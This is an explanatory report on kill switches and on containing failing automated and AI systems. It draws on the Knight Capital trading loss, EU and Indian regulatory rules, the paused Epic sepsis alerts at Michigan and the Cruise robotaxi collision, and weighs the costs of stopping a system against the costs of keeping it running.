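The technology team searched for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code, and customers' orders still arrived with the flag that activated Power Peg, so they began to malfunction like the eighth. Going back to an earlier version is a common fallback, but it is safe only if that version can handle what the system now receives, and nobody had checked that it could.

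Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a stop after 5 minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. Assuming an even rate probably understates the saving, because the failed repair spread the fault to more servers and so losses are likely to have grown faster later on. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight unwound its positions. After 5 minutes it would have had roughly $740 million of them to unwind, against $6.65 billion after 45.

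Three delays determine how much harm a fault does, and the delay in making a decision accounted for almost all of this time. Staff had noticed the problem at the start, so a better detector would have told them little new. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, they tried to fix the fault, as engineers usually do.

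Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS as a whole without understanding the cause of the malfunction, but to cut off only the faulty server, they first had to identify it. Disconnecting SMARS would have been a fairly narrow measure, because most of the firm's trading went through other systems. Knight normally accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares, and SMARS for about 1%.

Knight had also reviewed its controls in 2011, but it largely listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. That October, after a weekend test, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used the test data to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not consider whether another could send large numbers of bad orders to the market for a different reason.

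### The American rule: limits before the order leaves

Knight was already subject to a rule about such failures. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market-access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to maintain controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. According to *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and make sure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the broker cannot leave a hedge fund that trades through its connection to police its own orders. The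 broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Most of these are pre-trade limits, which check an order before it reaches the exchange. Knight had some of them. One kept the price limit on a customer's order within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, such as the 212 that triggered the malfunction. It would also have passed any child order at an ordinary price, however many there were. A control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in could have caught the fault. A capital limit for the whole firm, linked to an automatic block on further orders, could also have stopped the excess orders. The rule required such a limit, but Knight did not have one.

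The rule mainly concerns prevention, but the SEC also criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt SMARS when it behaved abnormally. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale listed the ability to halt a system in these circumstances among the SEC's expectations and advised other brokers to consider whether their own controls were adequate. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

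### What a European firm must be able to cancel

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) explicitly requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in an emergency, at any trading venue it uses. This includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

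Because a European trading firm has to label every order it sends in advance, it can carry out a partial stop. If one algorithm malfunctions, the firm can withdraw that algorithm's orders and leave all other orders in place, which amounts to localisation. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had to withdraw two models worldwide because it could not sort its users by the category in the government's order.

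The firm holds the power to cancel orders and decides which employees have access to the kill switch. Compliance staff must either have direct access or be able to reach someone who does at all times, though the European Commission did not reserve the switch for a particular job title. The firm also needs a written policy on using it. Traders asked whether the rules required a single button connected to every system. In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, answered that a firm may use a combination of switches and procedures suited to its systems, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

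The European definition of a kill switch is narrower than the everyday sense of turning a machine off. It covers cancelling orders, which removes them from the exchange but does not necessarily stop the program that sent them. If Knight had cancelled its outstanding orders after 5 minutes but left SMARS running, the program would have replaced them within moments. The regulation therefore requires separate arrangements for shutting down the algorithm, along with several controls that act earlier or later.

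| Control | When it acts | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Automatically, before an order reaches the exchange | Orders with an abnormal price, value or size, and excessive numbers of messages | Harmful orders that stay within every limit |
| Execution throttle | Automatically, after a set number of repeated executions | Further trading by the system, until a designated employee re-enables it | Orders already at the exchange; completed trades |
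| Kill functionality | When the firm decides | Orders at the exchange that nobody has yet accepted | Completed trades; a program that may send more orders |
| Shutdown of the algorithm | When the firm decides, or as the response to an alert | New orders from that program | Orders already at the exchange; completed trades |
| Management of open positions | After the stop | Further exposure to price changes, as staff close the positions | Losses that the firm has already made |

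The throttle fits Knight's case best because it would have limited the trades without anyone having to notice the malfunction or decide to act. With a hypothetical and very generous limit of 1,000 executions per customer order, the 212 orders could have produced at most 212,000 trades, about 5% of the actual number. The regulation also includes a simple rule for reinstatement. A designated employee must turn the system back on, but does not have to find the cause first.

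A European firm's monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight's average rate, five seconds meant some 7,400 trades and a painful but survivable loss of about $850,000. Any further losses depend on how quickly staff respond. The regulation requires remedial action "as soon as possible" but sets no specific time limit.

These duties come on top of testing, and the regulation doesn't exempt an algorithm that passes its tests. A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from the live market, set limits on its trading before deployment and validate its systems every year. The annual review must check that the firm's systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can withstand market stress, in tests at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. The regulation doesn't distinguish between algorithms that follow written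 rules and those that learned from data, so a firm that trades with an AI model has the same obligations. Britain has kept these requirements since leaving the EU. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, in the Financial Conduct Authority's online rulebook, lists the chapter's latest update as October 2025.

### The danger of stopping halfway

Traders reasonably object to abrupt stops. Many strategies consist of two trades that offset each other, and a stop between them can create a risk that the strategy was designed to avoid. If someone stops a program after it buys $50 million of shares but before it sells futures of the same value, a 3% fall in the market costs the firm $1.5 million. A large firm that suddenly withdraws all its orders can also leave other investors with fewer people to trade with, when prices may already be moving quickly. Stopping a vehicle in traffic poses a similar problem,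 because the place where it stops may be dangerous.

The European rules take this objection into account. A firm must still be able to shut down its algorithm, but without creating disorderly trading conditions, and it must have other ways to manage the orders and positions that remain. ESMA also recommends gradual procedures. In the example, the firm could block new purchases, cancel outstanding purchase orders and have an employee sell the futures by hand. If the firm's pre-trade limits block that sale, the regulation allows an exception for a specific trade, after risk-management staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

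Knight's positions give little reason to keep a faulty program running. The firm ended up with billions of dollars in shares to unwind, but SMARS had created those positions and was adding to them every second. In a malfunction of this kind, stopping the program earlier leaves fewer open positions. The case for keeping a program running is stronger when it is working properly and the alarm is false, or when the fault lies in one half of a hedged strategy. A firm can prepare for both situations by deciding in advance which programs it may cut off outright and which need someone ready to take over the position.

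### The Reserve Bank of India on AI models

Besides trading, banks use AI for tasks such as lending decisions, fraud checks and customer service. On 24 June 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), published draft guidance for commercial and cooperative banks, other lenders and credit information companies. The draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026*, asks them to establish human oversight of AI models, including "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". An override replaces a model's decision, a suspension interrupts the model's use and a deactivation ends it, although the draft defines none of these terms.

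The RBI's paragraph on kill switches does not specify a trigger. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that banks must be able to shut a model down immediately if it produces harmful or erroneous outputs, which would be a sensible trigger but is not in the RBI's text. The closest equivalent is a general provision that a lender should act in time when a model's risk exceeds what it will accept, for example by restricting or retiring the model. A separate paragraph on continuity mentions unavailable models, declining performance and failure as disruptions to plan for. A bank would have to turn these into thresholds itself, such as the error rate at which the employee on duty may switch off a lending model.

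The draft also implies, without stating it, that a validated model still needs a kill switch. It calls for independent validation of every model before and after deployment, and again when the model changes. It asks for deactivation mechanisms for AI models generally, with no exemption for those that have passed validation. A bank would still have to validate a supplier's model itself, even if the supplier provided a certificate.

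The draft suggests limiting the use of a model when its supplier discloses too little about it, setting boundaries on what a model can do, and letting customers switch from a chatbot to a person. These measures confine a model from the start. The draft does not mention localisation by name, and it has no provision for banks to confine a fault after it appears, for instance by turning off a lending model for one product or region while it continues elsewhere.

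The RBI issued the final guidance in December 2026. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the RBI still expects lenders to be able to override or shut down AI models through kill switches, but it sets no uniform standard for them, although some respondents had asked for one. The guidance has no implementation deadline, so each lender decides when to adopt it. It also permits a lender to use a model before validation in exceptional circumstances, with suitable controls and approvals. Being able to shut it down matters more for such a model because nobody has yet established how well it works.

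The final text focuses particularly on AI that can use tools, reach other systems or act by itself. Business Standard's *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* reports that lenders using such systems need human oversight and must verify the outputs. If a supplier does not reveal a model's design or training data, a bank may validate the model by comparing its outputs with benchmarks or past results and checking that they are stable. This is a practical concession, but testing only outputs may miss a function that lies dormant, as Power Peg did for years.

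The RBI narrowed its definition of a model at the same time. The draft included "decision-based rules", but the final version excludes deterministic, rule-based systems that do not use statistical or similar techniques. A program like SMARS would probably fall outside the definition. Lenders must still manage the risks of such a program if it is important to their business, but the RBI specifically expects a kill switch only for AI. Knight's experience is a reason to doubt that division, because the program that lost $460 million was rule-based.

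### Keeping the bank open while the model is off

In its draft, the RBI asks lenders to include models in their continuity plans and lists manual work, a substitute model and back-up arrangements as possible fallbacks. It does not specify how much of the normal workload a fallback must handle, and workload is the difficult part of reverting to manual work.

Suppose a hypothetical bank has to switch off a fraud model that checks 60,000 payments an hour. If 50 employees can each check 20 payments an hour, they can handle 1,000, or less than 2% of the total. Holding the other 59,000 would effectively close the bank, and releasing them unchecked would let fraud through, so a workable plan has to divide them up. The bank might allow small payments to familiar recipients under fixed limits, have staff check the largest payments, and delay unusual transfers to new accounts. It also has to test this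 arrangement with real employees, since a fallback that exists only in a policy document could fail when it is needed, as Knight's older code did.

A narrower control can reduce the need to interrupt service for everyone. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) describes a "Stop Switch", proposed by the RBI in November 2026, that would let customers block outgoing payments from their accounts. The proposal concerns payment fraud, not AI, but it shows how such a control could work in banking. A customer who notices a suspicious transfer could stop further losses from one account while the bank continues to serve the rest.

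A substitute model can fail along with the model it is meant to replace. The RBI's draft warns lenders about depending on a few AI suppliers and about supplier updates that change how a model behaves. If a bank's main fraud model and its back-up both run on the same supplier's system, one faulty update or suspension order can disable both, leaving the bank with only its staff and its fixed rules.

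## Performance failure: sepsis alerts switched off in a hospital

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off sepsis alerts from an AI model that, unlike Knight Capital's trading program, was still running as its developer had intended. The pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, and nurses were receiving more alerts than they could handle.

The Epic Sepsis Model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment has to start quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, built the model to warn staff early. Every 15 minutes it calculates a score from 0 to 100 from the patient's record. According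 to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score is the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's staff received an alert when the score of a patient on the wards reached 6. A nurse or doctor then had to examine the patient and decide what to do, so every false alert took up their time.

Epic had validated the model before hospitals used it. The model drew on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication. None of those patients had COVID-19. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and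 a perfect model would score 1.

### Nurses noticed and a committee decided

Nurses at Michigan reported the flood of alerts, and the hospital's committee for governing clinical AI decided to pause them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) dates the pause to between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. The committee had the authority that Knight's technicians lacked, and it acted before anyone had measured the model's accuracy on the new patients.

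Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the problem to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on. Before the pandemic, fever was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but in April 2020 many patients had a fever because of a virus. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the letter, chaired the committee, so this is partly the hospital's own explanation.

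Neither paper mentions a replacement for the alerts. Doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis by examining patients and ordering tests. Hospitals also have older screening rules, which count signs such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate. But rules that count fevers would also have worked poorly for COVID-19 patients.

The 24-hospital study, which included Michigan, later checked the nurses' impression against alert counts. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from about 9% before the pandemic to 21% three weeks after the first COVID-19 case. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients had fallen by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. At the old rate, the remaining patients would have triggered about 620 alerts a day.

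These figures confirm the extra workload, but they don't show that the additional alerts were wrong, because the remaining patients were sicker on average and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Dataset shift is a plausible but unproven explanation in this case. The committee had good reason to act either way, since even a correct alert is of little use if nobody has time to answer it.

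### The original model and its successor

The model had performed poorly at Michigan even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients there between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, well below Epic's figures.

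At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. Its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it did not flag, was 83%.

Some of the gap between these results and Epic's came from different definitions of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researchers accept that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but object that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) raises a more serious doubt. It reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before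 patients had received tests or treatment. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood test, the order itself may raise the score, and the doctor would learn little from the resulting alert.

All these results concern the original model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With each version set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the visits flagged by the new version involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The new version scored lowest on both measures at Michigan.

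By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. All four health systems, including Michigan, used the original for live alerts until they installed the new version, so Michigan had reinstated it at some point after the pause. The study does not record when or on what conditions.

### How a change in patients spoils the alerts

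A model can become less useful when fewer patients have sepsis, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If 100 patients have sepsis, the model flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 who don't. If only 20 patients have sepsis, it flags 16 of them and 98 of the other 980. The share of correct alerts falls from 47% to 14%.

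The general relation, in which *p* is the share of patients with the disease, is:

share of alerts that are correct = sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Finlayson and colleagues describe a different change at Michigan, where more patients without bacterial sepsis looked as if they had it. This lowers the specificity, and the table also includes a case in which it drops to 75%.

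| Situation, per 1,000 patients | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Fewer patients have sepsis | 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| More patients resemble sepsis cases | 100 | 80 | 225 | 26% |

When more patients resemble sepsis cases, the total number of alerts rises from 170 to 305, and nurses complain. When fewer patients have sepsis, the total falls to 114 and staff have less work, but six out of seven alerts are now wrong. A hospital that monitors only the number of alerts would miss this problem.

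A model can become less accurate even if the patients stay the same. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly became less accurate when the data-management software changed. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

### Choosing a threshold in advance

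A performance failure often has no clear starting point, unlike Knight's malfunction, which investigators could trace to one server and one morning. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010, on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case than it had in the earlier period and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Ward staff would struggle to notice this change because each new error looks like the errors the model has always made.

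Reliable results also arrive late, because a hospital often has to review the record of a patient's whole stay to find out whether an alert was right. Michigan's validation covered patients up to October 2019, and the results appeared in June 2021.

The alert can also distort the record. If a nurse acts on a warning and antibiotics stop an infection early, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the correct warning counts as false. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues warn that an alert can also make the model appear more accurate than it is. The alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which the study's definition treats as evidence of a suspected infection.

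Alert counts are available the same day, so they are a useful early signal. In the 24-hospital data, the share of patients with an alert was 9% or 10% in each of the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case. It was 11% one week after the week of that case, 15% after two weeks and 21% after three. A rule requiring a review at 12% would have triggered one after two weeks. A rule requiring a review when the total number of alerts reached 20% above its previous weekly high would have taken a week longer, because the falling number of patients partly hid the rise. Such thresholds are easy to choose with hindsight, and figures from one hospital would fluctuate more than this average.

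Staff also have to check a sample of alerts, because accuracy can fall without increasing the number of alerts, but small samples can mislead. Suppose that 25% of alerts are normally correct and that the hospital will stop the model if the share falls to 15%. With 40 alerts a week, the share would fall that low by chance in about one week in ten, even if the model had not changed. Pooling four weeks of alerts reduces the chance to well below 1%, but a real failure could then continue for a month. The hospital has to decide beforehand how many needless stops it will accept in order to stop a failing model sooner.

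Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up a governance committee, monitor accuracy and give clinicians an easy way to report concerns. They list temporarily deactivating the system as one remedy for unexpected events but give no threshold for doing so. A suitable threshold would depend on local staffing, since a ward with a dedicated sepsis nurse can handle more false alerts than one where nurses already have too many patients.

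### One ward or the whole hospital

Michigan paused the alerts, but it might have been able to confine them to the patients for whom they still worked. Suppose a hospital has 600 ordinary patients, 60 of them with sepsis, and 400 patients with a new virus, 20 of them with sepsis. The model's sensitivity is 80% for both groups. Its specificity is 90% for ordinary patients but only 60% for those with the virus.

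| Where the alerts stay on | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 64 | 206 | 24% |
| Ordinary wards only | 48 | 54 | 47% |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 | – |

Confinement removes about three-quarters of the false alerts and keeps three-quarters of the correct ones. This is better than switching the alerts off everywhere if the hospital knows which patients belong to which group. Early in an epidemic it may not know this, because test results are slow and patients with the virus share wards with everyone else. The software must also allow separate settings for each ward. Staff need to know where the alerts are off, or they may assume that a patient without an alert is not at risk.

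Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis cases, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. According to the 2026 validation, the new version probably works better for infections patients already have on arrival than for those they catch in hospital. A hospital could therefore keep alerts on in the emergency department while it reviews them on the wards. It would first need to confirm the difference in its own data, since a comparison between hospitals may not hold between wards.

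A hospital can also raise the score that triggers an alert. This reduces the workload everywhere, but the model will miss more cases. The hospital also can't assume that a threshold used elsewhere will work. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the new version, one health system in the 2026 study needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37.

Whichever option it chooses, the hospital can keep calculating scores without showing them to staff. Finlayson and colleagues recommend doing this when a hospital introduces a model in a new setting. It would also let the committee compare the hidden scores with patients' outcomes before turning the alerts back on.

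### Recalls soon after authorisation

A hospital committee can switch off a model only in its own hospital, while a manufacturer's recall covers every affected customer. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a product, such as with a software fix, as well as removing it.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. Of these recalls, 43% began within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, known as 510(k). This route does not require manufacturers to test a device prospectively on people. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after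 more than three years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for other device features. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a first-year recall risk of 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link between recalls and missing validation, but the two teams studied largely the same devices, so their results are not independent.

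The low overall recall rate is only mildly reassuring. Manufacturers must report adverse events to the FDA, and health workers can do so voluntarily, but these reports are better at revealing a device that visibly injures someone than one that gradually misses more cases.

The FDA has addressed AI devices mainly through guidance. It finalised non-binding recommendations at the end of 2024 to simplify their approval, according to TechTarget, and had authorised more than 1,200 by July 2025. Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the agency issued draft guidance in January 2025 on the data and documents manufacturers need to show that an AI device is safe and effective. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' figures but remained committed to safe and effective devices. Neither the recommendations nor the draft guidance obliges a manufacturer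 to withdraw a model whose accuracy falls below a set level.

Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Without those data, a device would have to leave the market even if nobody had proved that it had failed. But a useful device could disappear because its maker, perhaps a small company, had not finished a study in time.

### What patients lose when the alerts stop

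A trading program places no more orders once it is stopped, but patients still develop sepsis after a hospital switches off its alerts. Switching off the alerts is therefore safe only if staff have another way to find the patients the model would have flagged.

Switching off sepsis alerts could lead to more deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that pooled 18 studies of deaths, associates alert systems with a 19% lower risk of dying. If 150 of 1,000 patients would die without alerts, a 19% reduction would save about 28. However, the review covered various alert systems, and hospitals may improve other parts of their sepsis care when they install one. At MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned patients to standard care with or without Epic's warning. They ended the trial early and turned the warnings on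 for everyone, according to the Healthcare IT News interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Epic's representative credited the hospital's teamwork as well as the software.

The likely loss at Michigan was much smaller. In the 2021 validation, the original model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is about 17 a month, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged. Alerts might have led to earlier treatment for some of those patients, so the pause probably did some harm. But in April 2020 the alerts were taking nurses away from other severely ill patients, and the committee's decision looks reasonable on the evidence it had.

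Pausing alerts would be a harder decision with the new version, which typically flagged the patients it correctly identified 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. The four health systems in the 2026 study had also come to depend on such models. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals needed live alerts for patient care. A hospital that depends on live alerts needs a fallback that its staff have practised, such as a bedside check by nurses on every shift. However, this check takes up nursing time, which was already short when Michigan paused its alerts.

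## Stopping a vehicle safely: the Cruise robotaxi collision

Nurses can still examine patients after a hospital switches off its sepsis alerts, but a driverless car has nobody on board to take over. On 2 October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) during a manoeuvre meant to make the stop safer.

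### Where and when Cruise could drive

Cruise needed permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless vehicles may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry passengers. By August 2023, Cruise could offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but could charge for them only in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. (CPUC, 2023). On 10 August, the commission let it charge throughout the city at any hour.

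Limits of this kind make up a vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) mentions hours, geography, road types, speeds and weather. The operator enforces the geographical limits with a geofence, a boundary on the digital map that the software may not plan a route across. Both are localisation controls. If a fault appears only in heavy rain, the operator can keep its vehicles off the road then and run them the rest of the time. But the software has to recognise the rain, and a vehicle that is on a trip when the rain starts still has to stop somewhere.

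San Francisco had asked the commission to keep the expanded service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours. Callers to 911 had reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless vehicles, most of them Cruise's, between late May and the end of December 2022. Some blocked buses, trams or fire engines. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2023), later reported that driverless vehicles had impeded emergency crews more than 50 times. The commission replied that the city's arguments were not valid grounds for a formal protest, though it acknowledged the problems and noted that it could suspend its permission.

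None of these limits would clearly have prevented the October collision. The robotaxi was travelling at no more than 19.1 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, and it was empty. Even before August, Cruise could have sent a driverless vehicle there at that hour.

### The collision, second by second

In January 2024, Cruise published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Cruise commissioned both, but they include much that is unflattering to the company. The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman crossing ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's.

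| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 18.6 mph, then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, with the woman underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in its wheel speeds triggers another stop |
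| 8.8 | It comes to its final rest |

Exponent calculated that, to avoid hitting her, the robotaxi would have had to command the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. That is when she landed in its lane, so if it had waited until then, it would have had to react instantly. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, concludes that it had time to stop. Braking in response to the collision in the next lane would have given it about two more seconds, but the software did not account for the possibility that the Nissan and the woman might collide. Exponent believes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

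The two analyses agree much more closely about what happened next. According to Exponent, an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the vehicle where it was or directed it to pull over out of traffic. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the response depended on what the vehicle had hit, where on the vehicle the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case the front bumper had struck the woman, but the software identified a side impact and therefore directed the vehicle to pull over.

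The error arose because the software worked out the point of impact from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was lying so low and so close to the vehicle that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected only one raised leg. The leg was bent towards the next lane, so the software tracked her as being beside the vehicle.

The software chose the wrong response because it had the location wrong. Better recognition of pedestrians would not have corrected this choice. The software had lost track of her as a person, but after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a possible person anyway.

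A map error also contributed. The robotaxi had stopped in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software rejected the position and looked for a place to stop further on. The vehicle reached 7.7 mph while dragging the woman. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the collision. The robotaxi carried out its stopping routine as programmed, but used false information about where the woman was. Cruise still reported the behaviour as a safety defect. This was reasonable, because a stopping routine should allow for sensor errors caused by a collision.

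Engineers call the aim of such a routine a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name overstates the safety of the result, because the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least dangerous option. Pulling over usually protects passengers and other drivers from a rear-end collision, but it is the wrong manoeuvre when somebody is under the car.

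A different safeguard stopped the dragging. The woman's body resisted the vehicle's movement, so the vehicle's wheels turned at different speeds. A system that monitored for malfunctions detected the mismatch and put the vehicle into what Cruise called a degraded state. Cruise had five such states, ranging from a minor fault that could wait until the end of the day to a complete loss of automated driving, which required a quick stop in the lane. Koopman notes that the response here was a gradual stop that took three seconds. Without that stop, the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor had not detected a person, but it helped because it did not depend on the mistaken judgement about the point of impact.

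### Holding still until somebody checks

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona, about 700 miles away, connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact. The vehicle had paused for only a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to intervene remotely, and it was already pulling over when staff could see and hear what was happening. They could have intervened before it moved again only if the software had waited for a person, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends after a crash with a pedestrian.

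Waiting also blocks traffic. If a fleet had 200 collisions a year with something other than a vehicle, and each robotaxi stayed put for three minutes while somebody checked the cameras, the stops would block lanes for a total of 10 hours a year across the whole city. Some would delay a bus or an ambulance, but that seems acceptable if it prevents one dragging. Waiting after every minor software warning would be much harder to justify, because San Francisco was already complaining about unplanned stops.

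Staying still can't be an absolute rule either. A vehicle on a railway crossing or next to a fire should usually move, even after a collision. A factory machine's emergency stop can end with the power off, but the safe state of a car depends on what is around and underneath it. An operator can make staying still the default after a car hits what may be a person, and list the few dangers that override it.

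Unnecessary braking can also cause a collision. Smart Cities Dive reported that Cruise recalled all 1,194 vehicles in its US fleet in 2024 because older software might make them brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind.

### Three weeks before the fleet stopped

By the morning after the collision, more than 100 Cruise employees had learned that the robotaxi had dragged the woman. The company briefed several agencies that day, but it volunteered only what happened before the dragging and concentrated on correcting news reports that left out the Nissan. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage Cruise showed the department ended at the initial stop. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection. The law firm could not establish which video they had played, and it did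 not interview the regulators. Either way, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the DMV officials left the meeting unaware of it.

The department received the complete footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits 11 days later. If it had received the footage on 3 October and taken just as long, it would have suspended them on 14 October. When a regulator depends on the operator for evidence, waiting for that evidence can take up much of the regulator's response time.

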